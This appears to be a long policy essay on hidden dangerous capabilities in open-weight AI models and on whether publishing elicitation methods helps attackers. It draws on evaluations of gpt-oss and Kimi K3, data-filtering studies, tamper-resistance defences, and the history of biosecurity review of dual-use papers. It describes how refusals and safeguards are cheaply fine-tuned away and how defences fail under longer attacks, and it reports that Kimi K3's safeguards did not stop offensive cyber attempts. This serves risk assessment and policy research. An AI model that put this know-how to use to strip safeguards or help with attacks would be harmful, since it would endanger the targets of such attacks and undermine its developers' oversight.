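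Neither training the model not to refuse nor giving it a browser helped with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests, and the browser provided useful information only 4% of the time. On professional-level puzzles, the gain from training was within the margin of error. No version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and several ways of sampling more answers added four percentage points at most. The model mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with security, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on an approach that was working. It had already been trained extensively on such general skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a little more training made no difference.

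They also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. Someone searching published code for weaknesses on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone breaking into a live system would probably set off alarms long before then.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either field. This conclusion calls for some caution because OpenAI was testing its own product shortly before a planned release. The test may also have missed things, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology text that OpenAI had left out of the original training.

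Even so, this is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a well-trained model has large hidden abilities that a clever technique could release. The largest gains in the previous section came from asking a model to show its working instead of giving a bare answer. A model that its developer has already trained heavily to reason and use tools has less to gain this way. Casper and colleagues are less reassured. They point out that small amounts of fine-tuning and longer reasoning have lifted some models well above their advertised abilities, and that the size of this gap in open-weight models remains poorly understood.

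Wallace and colleagues mainly asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. They didn't fine-tune the competing models, so if anything they overstated the addition. But this comparison has a weakness, because a developer can pass it every time while the danger grows, if each release adds only a little to the one before. Wallace and colleagues also point this out and recommend judging absolute risk as well.

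### What later releases have changed

Newer open-weight models have surpassed the hacking result. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot had announced for open-weight release that month. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, and step 28.5 for the best American models.

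The simulated network had no active defenders and the testers gave the model its first foothold, so a real company would be harder to attack. Kimi K3 was also much weaker than the leading models at a separate test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The most serious outcome was full control over what the target runs, which Kimi K3 never achieved in 41 tasks and the best models achieved in about 20. OpenAI's test used different networks, so comparing the results doesn't give an exact rate of progress. But gpt-oss could not finish any network without hints, even after OpenAI had done its best to make it dangerous, and a year later Kimi K3 finished one unmodified. For hacking, ordinary progress in training has so far mattered much more than techniques for bringing out hidden ability. UK AISI and CAISI also report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive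 work.

Biology is harder to judge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best systems are now up to 90% better than human experts at helping troubleshoot laboratory experiments, a skill close to the one gpt-oss lacked. That figure covers frontier models in general. Open-weight models have followed the frontier closely on other abilities, so some may well have caught up in troubleshooting too, unless their developers kept the relevant text out of training. A test like OpenAI's would help settle this, but when Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

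### Why missing knowledge costs more than a refusal

A refusal is close to a single choice between answering and declining, and the model makes it in much the same way for thousands of different requests. Training that changes the choice on a hundred requests tends to change it on the rest. The training doesn't have to supply the knowledge needed to write the answer, because that knowledge is already in the weights.

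Missing knowledge doesn't generalise like that. Suppose a task depends on 5,000 separate facts and each takes 20 bits to specify. Training must then supply about 100,000 bits, because learning one fact doesn't help the model learn another. Someone also has to collect text that contains the facts, which means knowing what to look for. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length is meant to measure this difference.

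To test data filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents about hazardous biology. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier then decided which of the flagged ones to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about the removed subject and about as well on everything else.

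O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times longer than models that had learned the material and received a safeguard afterwards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit-breaking, the defence that diverts a model's activations, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the hazardous subject because their weights held no knowledge of it to recover.

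The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that computing is no great obstacle and suggest that data may be. They used an existing collection of fairly harmless text as a stand-in for dangerous material. The project that produced this collection and its test questions cost over $200,000. Good material on an actual weapon would presumably be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

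In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents gave a factor of only about 30. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging, although the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger. The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model knew before any further training. Rathi and Radford report a smaller advantage against later retraining, with the filtered model about ten times as resistant to being taught medicine as one treated with a leading method for removing knowledge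 after training.

The disappointing gpt-oss result mentioned in the first section may not conflict with these findings. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. But halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing a subject, because a model can learn a fact from half as many documents.

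Filtering has clearer limits elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage well, and someone running a private copy can connect it to a search tool. They reply that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. That seems right for a single fact, but Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, and it is unclear how much a large model that knows the subject would gain over one that doesn't. Filtering also does little about tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up from almost any text. It is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because the coding ability that makes a model valuable also makes it useful for attacks, as Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) observe in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*.

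### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer who doesn't want to remove knowledge can try to make the safeguards themselves harder to undo. One common approach is to rehearse the attack. During safety training, the developer takes the current weights $\theta$, simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run to get altered weights $\theta'$, and penalises the original model for what the altered one can do:

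$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary training loss for a model that is both safe and useful. $R$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In some versions, $R$ is large if the altered model has become harmful, and in others if it is still useful, so that an attacker who succeeds ends up with a broken model.

However, $\theta'$ is only a few steps from $\theta$. The formula does not control what happens a thousand steps later, and the attacker decides when to stop. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined fifteen defences and found some version of this limitation in all of them. They then applied six of the defences to four open-weight models and kept training each combination on the same harmful examples, under three settings. All 72 models ended up more harmful than at release, by an average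 of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale that Hossain and colleagues used. On one Llama model, under the most aggressive setting, the six defended versions finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

One exception was a defence that kept harmfulness low on one model at every point that Zloczower and colleagues checked. In several other runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which is a partial success because the attacker ends up with a less useful model. But a developer can't count on either outcome.

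Casper and colleagues report that people who propose defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best result in tests by outsiders is around several hundred training steps. One step can process several examples, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks. Hossain and colleagues also found that results depend on the strength of the attack. After they tuned one defence against a short attack with few harmful examples, it cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version they tried still ended at 0.82 or higher. Among the published Llama variants, the defence that most reduced the worst-case score, by 0.12, had already cut the model's score on the general-knowledge test by more than half.

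Resistance to several hundred training steps is a poor measure of security, because anyone who can run a hundred steps has the code, hardware and data to run a thousand. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### What the largest models demand

Most of these prices are for altering models that fit on one or two processors. The leading open-weight models can be far larger. Kimi K2, one of the models OpenAI used for comparison, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about a terabyte of memory, so just loading the model takes eight of the processors that O'Brien and colleagues used. Fine-tuning needs more, and someone has to know how to divide the work between machines. Renting that much hardware probably costs hundreds or thousands of dollars a day, which a small company or a determined individual could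 pay. There is little public evidence on what the complete job costs, including failed attempts, or how many people could do it.

Running an unaltered model is much easier, because commercial hosts rent access to it. AISI estimated that a full attempt at the 32-step network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for hosted Claude models. A model that doesn't refuse such work needs no alteration, so the expense of fine-tuning a very large model is mostly irrelevant to hacking.

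### Where the two premises hold

The first premise was that released weights contain dangerous abilities that don't show in ordinary use. Released models do have hacking abilities, but these are visible in ordinary use. For biology, the evidence supports the narrower claim that refusals conceal some knowledge the model already has. OpenAI's test found no further hidden abilities large enough to cross its threshold, but that result applies to one model from August 2025. It is still unclear whether today's stronger open-weight models have such abilities, though their developers could do a good deal to find out.

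The second premise was that bringing out these abilities costs little. This is true of removing refusals from models of up to 70 billion parameters, and it is true for almost anyone, since a person with no technical skill can download a copy that somebody else has altered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves and that highly motivated malicious actors are the main worry. Publishing another way to remove refusals changes very little for those actors, because the existing ways already work and are cheap.

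The premise fails when the model lacks the knowledge or skill. A million-dollar budget barely improved hacking ability, and knowledge that had been filtered out was hard to restore even with suitable text available. A government with its own AI programme might succeed without a published method, and a lone novice probably couldn't use one. A new method could make the most difference to a small, technically competent group with thousands of dollars to spend rather than millions. It would have to restore missing knowledge cheaply or add real skill, which is much more than getting a model to stop refusing requests.

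## When publishing a method helps attackers more than defenders

A small, technically competent group gains from a published method because it can use the method but probably couldn't have invented it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Less capable people can't apply the method, and more capable people would probably work it out for themselves.

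Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of AI research causes more misuse than it prevents. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as faster progress and economic growth, so a method could do badly on their test and still be worth publishing.

### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication adds little for attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this only by the most capable attackers. A government may employ researchers who could have written the paper themselves, but many other potential attackers have less talent and computing power. Publication also adds little for defenders if the developers already know about the weakness.

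Attackers must also be able to apply the method, which depends on what the researchers release. The idea behind a method mostly helps people who were close to having it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the description, and trained weights help people who could not afford the training. Researchers who publish the idea but not the code or weights therefore withhold the parts that would help the least capable attackers.

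Finally, publication helps attackers more when no defence exists or when the defence spreads slowly. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace such lock systems, building by building. They also note that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Elicitation methods are more useful to defenders, since a tester can run the same method an attacker would, but running it only finds the problem. Before release, the developer can respond by retraining the model or withholding it. After release, the finding serves mostly as a warning.

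One recommendation is to judge a line of research by what it may lead to. When OpenAI held back its text-generating model GPT-2 in 2019, one objection was that nobody could steer its output well enough for propaganda, but later models soon began to overcome that limitation. By this standard, a reviewer should ask what the successors to a steering method might do, even if the method itself has only improved arithmetic. The advice is sensible but needs a limit, because almost any method looks dangerous to a reviewer who imagines enough improvements.

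### Why software security is a poor guide

OpenAI called its gradual release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them also drew on software security, objecting that researchers in that field often wait only about a month before disclosing what they find. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that such comparisons rely on conclusions from a field where the facts happen to favour publication.

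Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix the flaw before telling the public. The company writes a patch, often within weeks, that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. By the time the researcher publishes the details, many of the vulnerable machines are safe, and other programmers can learn from the mistake. The publication deadline also puts pressure on the company to act.

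AI has recently weakened the case for long delays even in software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used programs, used to give companies 90 days to fix a flaw and another 30 for the patch to reach users. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team was dropping the extra 30 days and would shorten the 90-day period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. AI has made attackers more likely to find the same flaw during the wait, and attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. For similar reasons, Anthropic cut its own period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

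Both organisations still see a use for delay. Silvanovich sees a short-term benefit in giving companies time to speed up their repairs. Anthropic will agree to a longer schedule for flaws that people can't fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure, and Project Zero has made exceptions for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Released weights are probably more like hardware than ordinary software, though a manufacturer can at least sell a corrected chip to customers who want one.

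When someone finds a way to bring out a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, the developer can only publish a safer version. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that users may have good reason to refuse it. Unlike a software patch, which protects the person who installs it, a safety update often removes something the model could do, so the people who most want the dangerous ability have the strongest reason to keep the old file.

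Keeping a method secret can delay attacks on copies of a model that have already been released, but it doesn't fix those copies. The delay gives lasting protection only if people use the time to develop safer future models or defences outside the model. If nobody is working on either, attackers will be able to use the same method on the same weights when the delay ends.

Seger and colleagues describe an automated method for getting past refusals. Researchers developed it on two open-weight models, and it then worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Only those three companies could respond to the discovery, because they run their models on their own servers.

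### A simple model of rediscovery

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a group has found an elicitation method for a released model. Let $T$ be the number of months until independent rediscovery, when others find the same method without having seen the withheld work and make it generally known. Let $h$ be the harm that publication adds each month by helping attackers, and $b$ the harm it averts each month by helping defenders, for instance by exposing a weakness that a few attackers already use. After $T$ months everyone has the method either way, so publishing now makes a difference only until then:

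$$\text{net harm} = T(h-b)$$

With $h = 5$ and $b = 2$, publication does 3 units of net harm a month. The total is 9 units if others would find the method in 3 months, and 180 units if they would take 60 months.

Now suppose the method works only on a hosted model, and the company patches it one month after publication. Attackers benefit for a single month, while defenders benefit for all $T$ months, so the net harm is

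$$h - Tb$$

At $T = 3$ this is −1, so publication prevents slightly more harm than it causes. Coordinated disclosure is better still. If the group tells the company privately, waits a month for the patch and then publishes, attackers gain nothing and defenders lose only one month's benefit, so the net harm is $-(T-1)b$, or −4.

Publication isn't justified just because somebody else would soon have found the method, though people often defend it that way. With released weights, a short $T$ makes publication less harmful but can't make it beneficial while $h$ is larger than $b$. For the hosted model patched after publication, a short $T$ counts against publishing. If others would have found the method within two and a half months, defenders don't benefit for long enough to make up for the month of attacks.

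The model assumes that everyone learns the method on the date it is rediscovered. In practice, a government might find it in a month and keep it secret for years. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) concludes that easily rediscovered information is fairly safe to share if the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, since they probably have it already. Sharing it can be risky if the adversaries are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have found it.

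An average value of $h$ also hides large differences between methods. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports a count of 1,061 software flaws found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers are known to have used 14 of them, which is about the usual rate for software flaws. If elicitation methods follow the same pattern, most papers would add almost no harm and a few would cause nearly all of it.

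Rare catastrophes are a more serious omission. An expected harm of 180 units could mean 3 units every month for five years, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of 180,000. The model treats these as equal, but people can notice a steady harm and change course, and they may not be able to do so after a catastrophe. A cautious reviewer could reasonably give the second case much more weight. The monthly harm may also change. A method that does little with today's open-weight models might do a great deal with next year's, but the developers of those models might by then have built in a defence against it.

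Another assumption in the model is that withholding a method has no effect on how soon others find it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) observes that an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may conclude that it is valuable and look harder. AI makes even a vague hint more useful. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes someone whose AI agents could find a software flaw before the public patch, given only a rough idea of what the flaw involved. A laboratory that announces it is holding back a powerful elicitation method might therefore shorten $T$ considerably, even if it gives no details.

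### How soon others find the same method

Software provides the most direct measurements of rediscovery, and they vary widely. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated that independent parties rediscovered 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws. For Android and the Chrome browser, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. In the same year, Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years* reported that more than 200 flaws kept private by their finders stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. Both studies predate AI systems that find flaws, and Anthropic now reports a higher rate of rediscovery, without giving a figure.

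Finding a flaw in existing code is a different task from inventing a technique, so these numbers may not apply to elicitation methods. The replication of GPT-2 is also weak evidence about invention, because the students could read OpenAI's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe expect that many people could rebuild a model from a published description, but that very few outside AI research could have had the original insight.

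Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, offers some evidence that AI researchers seldom make the same discovery at the same time. Using 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2025, he looked for pairs of papers from the same period that had a similar influence on later work. Only four of the 162 candidate pairs were on the same topic, and he concludes that simultaneous discovery is about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. His estimate is probably too low, because researchers who learn that another group has beaten them often drop the project or turn it into a follow-up, so the second discovery doesn't appear in the record.

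There are also many cases of repeated invention. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists 14 features of AI systems that different groups invented independently at least three times. One is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each word to the others. It still has four separate origins if we count only inventions that came from different fields of application and share no authors. *Position* (2024), an argument for publishing negative results, gives the example of GoogLeNet and VGG, two influential image-recognition networks that separate teams developed in parallel. But these examples don't show what share of methods people reinvent, or how long it takes them.

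AI agents could shorten the wait. To see how closely they follow human research, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared the models' over 90,000 research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. On a measure of matching ideas, the proposals scored about 18% as high against the human papers as those papers scored against each other. The proposals often took up the same problems but rarely used the same concrete approaches, and running up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap.

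This suggests that a withheld method might stay undiscovered for some time even with many AI agents at work. However, the models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and they only wrote proposals. Someone trying to bring out one ability could have agents run hundreds of experiments on a downloaded model and keep whatever works. That search is much narrower than guessing what a whole research field will do next.

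An attacker also doesn't need to find the same method, only one that works about as well. For removing refusals, $T$ is effectively zero, because many methods that need little compute are already public. A method that used little compute to restore knowledge missing from a filtered model would have no such substitutes, so its $T$ could be much longer. Nobody seems to have measured $T$ directly for elicitation methods, and the available evidence fits an estimate of a few months about as well as one of several years.

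### The case for openness

Publication lets other researchers find mistakes, and research on latent abilities has needed much correction. In later tests, other researchers showed how little the noise test can recover from locked models and how far developers had overstated their tamper-resistant safeguards. If all this work had stayed private, testers might still be relying on a weak test and developers on weak safeguards.

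Lewis and colleagues describe how secrecy can delay this kind of correction. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence because there was no known treatment, which made the danger harder to assess and limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. Other laboratories later received samples of the bacterium and found that the toxin was less different than reported and that existing antitoxins did work against it.

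Openness also lets outsiders check what developers say about their own models. Outsiders who have the weights and know the best elicitation methods can repeat a test such as OpenAI's on gpt-oss and report whether they get a different result. Developers can also use published attacks to train stronger safeguards into their next models.

One reply is that most of these benefits don't require telling everyone. In the botulinum case, laboratories that had received samples made the correction, so limited sharing was enough once it happened. Seger and colleagues suggest giving researchers and auditors special access to models that are too dangerous to release, but acknowledge that such alternatives have shortcomings. One shortcoming is that nobody knows in advance who will find a mistake, so a scheme that admits only established laboratories could easily exclude the student who would have noticed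 it.

Publishing an attack also does less to improve safeguards for open-weight models than the argument for publishing implies. Tamper-resistant safeguards have failed so often that another published attack may mostly confirm that they are unreliable. It could still persuade developers to filter their training data, a defense that has held up better.

### The case for restraint

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some of these risks come from specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence. A general idea can also be dangerous, because a competent reader can fill in the details, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Drawing attention to information that is already public can add to the risk too, because it can direct someone who wants to do harm to one option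 among many.

Leaving the code and settings out of an elicitation paper removes only part of the hazard. Readers who learn only that a certain technique restored a dangerous ability with few resources would still know where to look and that the effort is worthwhile. Attackers can even benefit from a survey that ranks published methods. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* makes the related point that citations may each seem nearly harmless but together make dangerous details easy to find.

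Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt to suppress a finding may publicise it, because hostile readers can learn from a public argument over its release which approaches experts fear. Researchers can avoid this most easily by considering the risk before they begin the work, when there is nothing yet to suppress.

Even if most researchers withhold a dangerous method, a single one can make it public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this leads to too much publication even when everyone means well. Suppose $N$ groups have found the same dangerous method. Each estimates how good publishing would be for the world, with some random error, and publishes if its estimate is positive. If publication is harmful and each group has a probability $p$ of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least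 one publishes is $1-(1-p)^N$, the same formula as for repeated sampling.

Suppose the true value of publishing a method is −1, and each group publishes if its own estimate of that value is positive. If the errors in these estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single group wrongly publishes about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group publishes is about 50% with four groups and 97% with twenty. The outcome depends on the most optimistic group, whose estimate tends to be too high. These figures assume that the groups' errors are independent. Researchers who share training and opinions are more likely to make the same mistake, which weakens the effect.

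One remedy is for each group to require a higher estimated value before it publishes. In a version of their model where good and bad initiatives are equally likely, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four groups should publish only if it estimates the value at above 1, rather than above zero. The groups could also vote and accept the majority's decision, which works better because the result depends on the middle estimate rather than the extremes.

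Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much progress came from people who defied the majority, and a vote among those with access would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this point to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were often too deferential and benefited from a push towards independence. Scientists today, by contrast, win prizes for being first. This reply is fairly persuasive for AI research, where a group that waits can lose the credit for its work, but it doesn't show that the typical withheld method is harmful.

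The same reasoning applies to the claim that someone else will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set that claim aside and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". In the invented example, each group might expect others to publish within 3 months and estimate that going first would cause only 9 units of harm. But if $T$ is short only because every group reasons this way, a shared norm of restraint could lengthen it to 60 months and avoid 180 units of harm. This argument applies to a norm that most capable groups would follow. If even one of them would publish regardless, restraint by the rest still avoids only 9 units of harm.

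Giving many people a veto over publication creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same when any member of a group can block something good. If each of five reviewers has a veto and publication has a true value of +1, the chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it is about 58%. A majority vote avoids this too, but it requires the groups that have found a method to know about each other, and they may not be able to find out without revealing what they have found.

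## How the life sciences review dual-use papers

Biologists have argued about publishing dangerous findings for longer than AI researchers have, and they have more formal procedures for deciding what to publish. A risky project can face up to four checks. A funder decides whether to pay for it. The laboratory's institution reviews the plan and supervises the work. A journal decides whether to publish the results, and in what form. Occasionally, an export authority decides whether the manuscript may leave the country. In the United States, journal editors agreed on a policy in 2003, nine years before the government had a general one for the research it funds. As a result, the main check for many years came after the work was finished.

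### The cases that started it

In early 2001, Australian scientists working on a contraceptive for mice reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed many of the animals, including immunised ones. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes the resulting fear that someone could use the same technique to make smallpox deadlier. The scientists were trying to control a pest, so a funder reading their proposal would have had little reason to worry.

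The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed made dual-use papers a security concern. In 2003, a group of 32 editors, mostly from American journals, agreed to change or refuse a paper if the potential harm of publishing it outweighed the benefit. But as *Dual dual-use research of concern* records, they also held that papers must contain enough detail for others to reproduce the work, and an attacker would often need that same detail.

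The 2004 US National Academies report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as work that would defeat a vaccine or help a pathogen spread. It recommended that the committees already reviewing genetic engineering for safety also examine such experiments before they began. The report led the government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that same year. The board could give advice but could not forbid anything.

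In 2005, scientists reported rebuilding the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic and published its genetic sequence. The journals concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Rappert points out that these papers came at the end of a long series of funded and published studies, so anyone who objected to the project could have said so years before the manuscripts existed.

The advisory board proposed a fuller system in 2007. The lead scientist would first judge whether a project was "dual-use research of concern", meaning that others could directly misapply its results to cause harm. The institution would then assess the risk. The government did not officially respond for more than four years.

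### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, therefore had no general federal policy to apply when it paid for two projects on H5N1, a bird flu that seldom infects people but often kills those it does. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each found a way for the virus to pass between mammals through the air. In 2011 Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's submitted to *Nature*. The editors recognised that the results could help someone make a weapon and asked the advisory board whether to publish.

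In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board would accept publication only without the key information needed to repeat the experiments. The board judged that the possible benefits, such as new vaccines and better monitoring of birds for dangerous mutations, did not justify the security risk. It also worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the work, but at first gave this less weight.

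Health officials watching for a dangerous strain needed the missing details to know what to look for. American officials therefore proposed managed access, in which vetted applicants would get the sensitive details and everyone else would read a shortened paper. No organisation was ready to choose recipients in many countries, hold the full text and stop readers from passing it on. A meeting that the World Health Organization (WHO) convened in February 2012 concluded that such a system could not be ready in time.

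American policy was another obstacle. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that, under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research must be either open or classified. Both teams had worked in ordinary laboratories, so classifying their results afterwards was impractical, and the government could require cuts only by invoking export controls. The board's request would therefore take effect only if the authors and editors agreed to it.

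Participants at the WHO meeting, who had heard unpublished information about the experiments, recommended publishing both papers in full once officials had worked out how to explain them to the public. Meanwhile, about 40 flu researchers had voluntarily paused this kind of work, and the pause lasted a year. In late March the advisory board met again and reversed its decision, voting in favor of publishing revised versions of both papers. It said new information had made the work look less immediately useful to an attacker and more useful for public health.

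The vote on one of the papers was 12 to 6. Rappert quotes a leaked letter in which a board member complained that the discussion had been less about rigorous analysis than about "how to get us out of this difficult situation". The new information may have persuaded members, but the collapse of managed access had also changed the choice, because withholding the methods would now have meant withholding them from health officials too. Both papers were in print by the summer.

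The Dutch government also held that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, because European law requires one for exporting sensitive technology. The law exempts basic scientific research, and Fouchier argued that the exemption covered his work. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Erasmus then went to court to establish that he had never needed one. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, leaving open whether he had needed a licence.

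Unlike funders and journals, an export authority can make it illegal to send a paper abroad, no matter who paid for the research. But it normally has no way of knowing that a manuscript exists. The Dutch authorities knew about this one because it had been in the news for months. By the time they were deciding, the work was already complete and the whole field had heard about its main result.

### American policy from 2012 to 2025

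The US government issued its first general policy on such research on 29 March 2012, while the advisory board was reconsidering the two papers. It required federal agencies to review the work they funded on 15 especially dangerous agents and toxins (ClearanceJobs, 2012). Several more measures followed, many of them on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an infectious agent in ways that make it more harmful, easier to spread or able to infect new hosts, often to learn how it might evolve.

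| Year | Measure | What it covered | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Policy for federal agencies | 15 listed agents and toxins | Agencies review the research they fund |
| 2014 | Policy for institutions | The same list | Universities and other institutions review their own work |
| 2014 | Funding pause | Gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Federal funding stops |
| 2017 | New framework | Potential pandemic pathogens | Funding resumes, and a health department panel vets the riskiest proposals |
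| 2024 | Combined policy | Dual-use research of concern and enhanced pandemic pathogens | Clearer rules on which projects need the department's review |
| 2025 | Executive order | "Dangerous" gain-of-function research | Funding stops until a new policy is ready |

Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, observe that the debate had largely moved from biosecurity, which is about deliberate misuse, to biosafety, which is about accidents. Publication review can only help with misuse. Cutting the methods from a paper doesn't stop a virus from escaping the laboratory that made it, so the time to intervene is before anyone makes the virus. This helps explain why American policy has relied increasingly on research funders.

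People disagree about whether the funder used its power. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports a long-standing complaint that the policies of 2014, 2017 and 2024 never really restricted the most dangerous experiments. Critics often cite a 2016 case in which, during the funding pause, a committee of NIH scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes the vetting as informal and says that members relied on assumptions instead of checking further. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, and its reading of the emails is not neutral. Still, a funder might plausibly be lenient when judging projects that its own staff want to support.

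The executive order of May 2025 led to much blunter action. NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), issued that June, set out how the agency would carry out the order. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign organisations in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest until the new policy took effect.

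### The policy of July 2026

That policy is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Work falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and could also have serious consequences for society. In general terms, the outcomes are:

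- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
- weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
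- creating or recreating an agent that has been wiped out.

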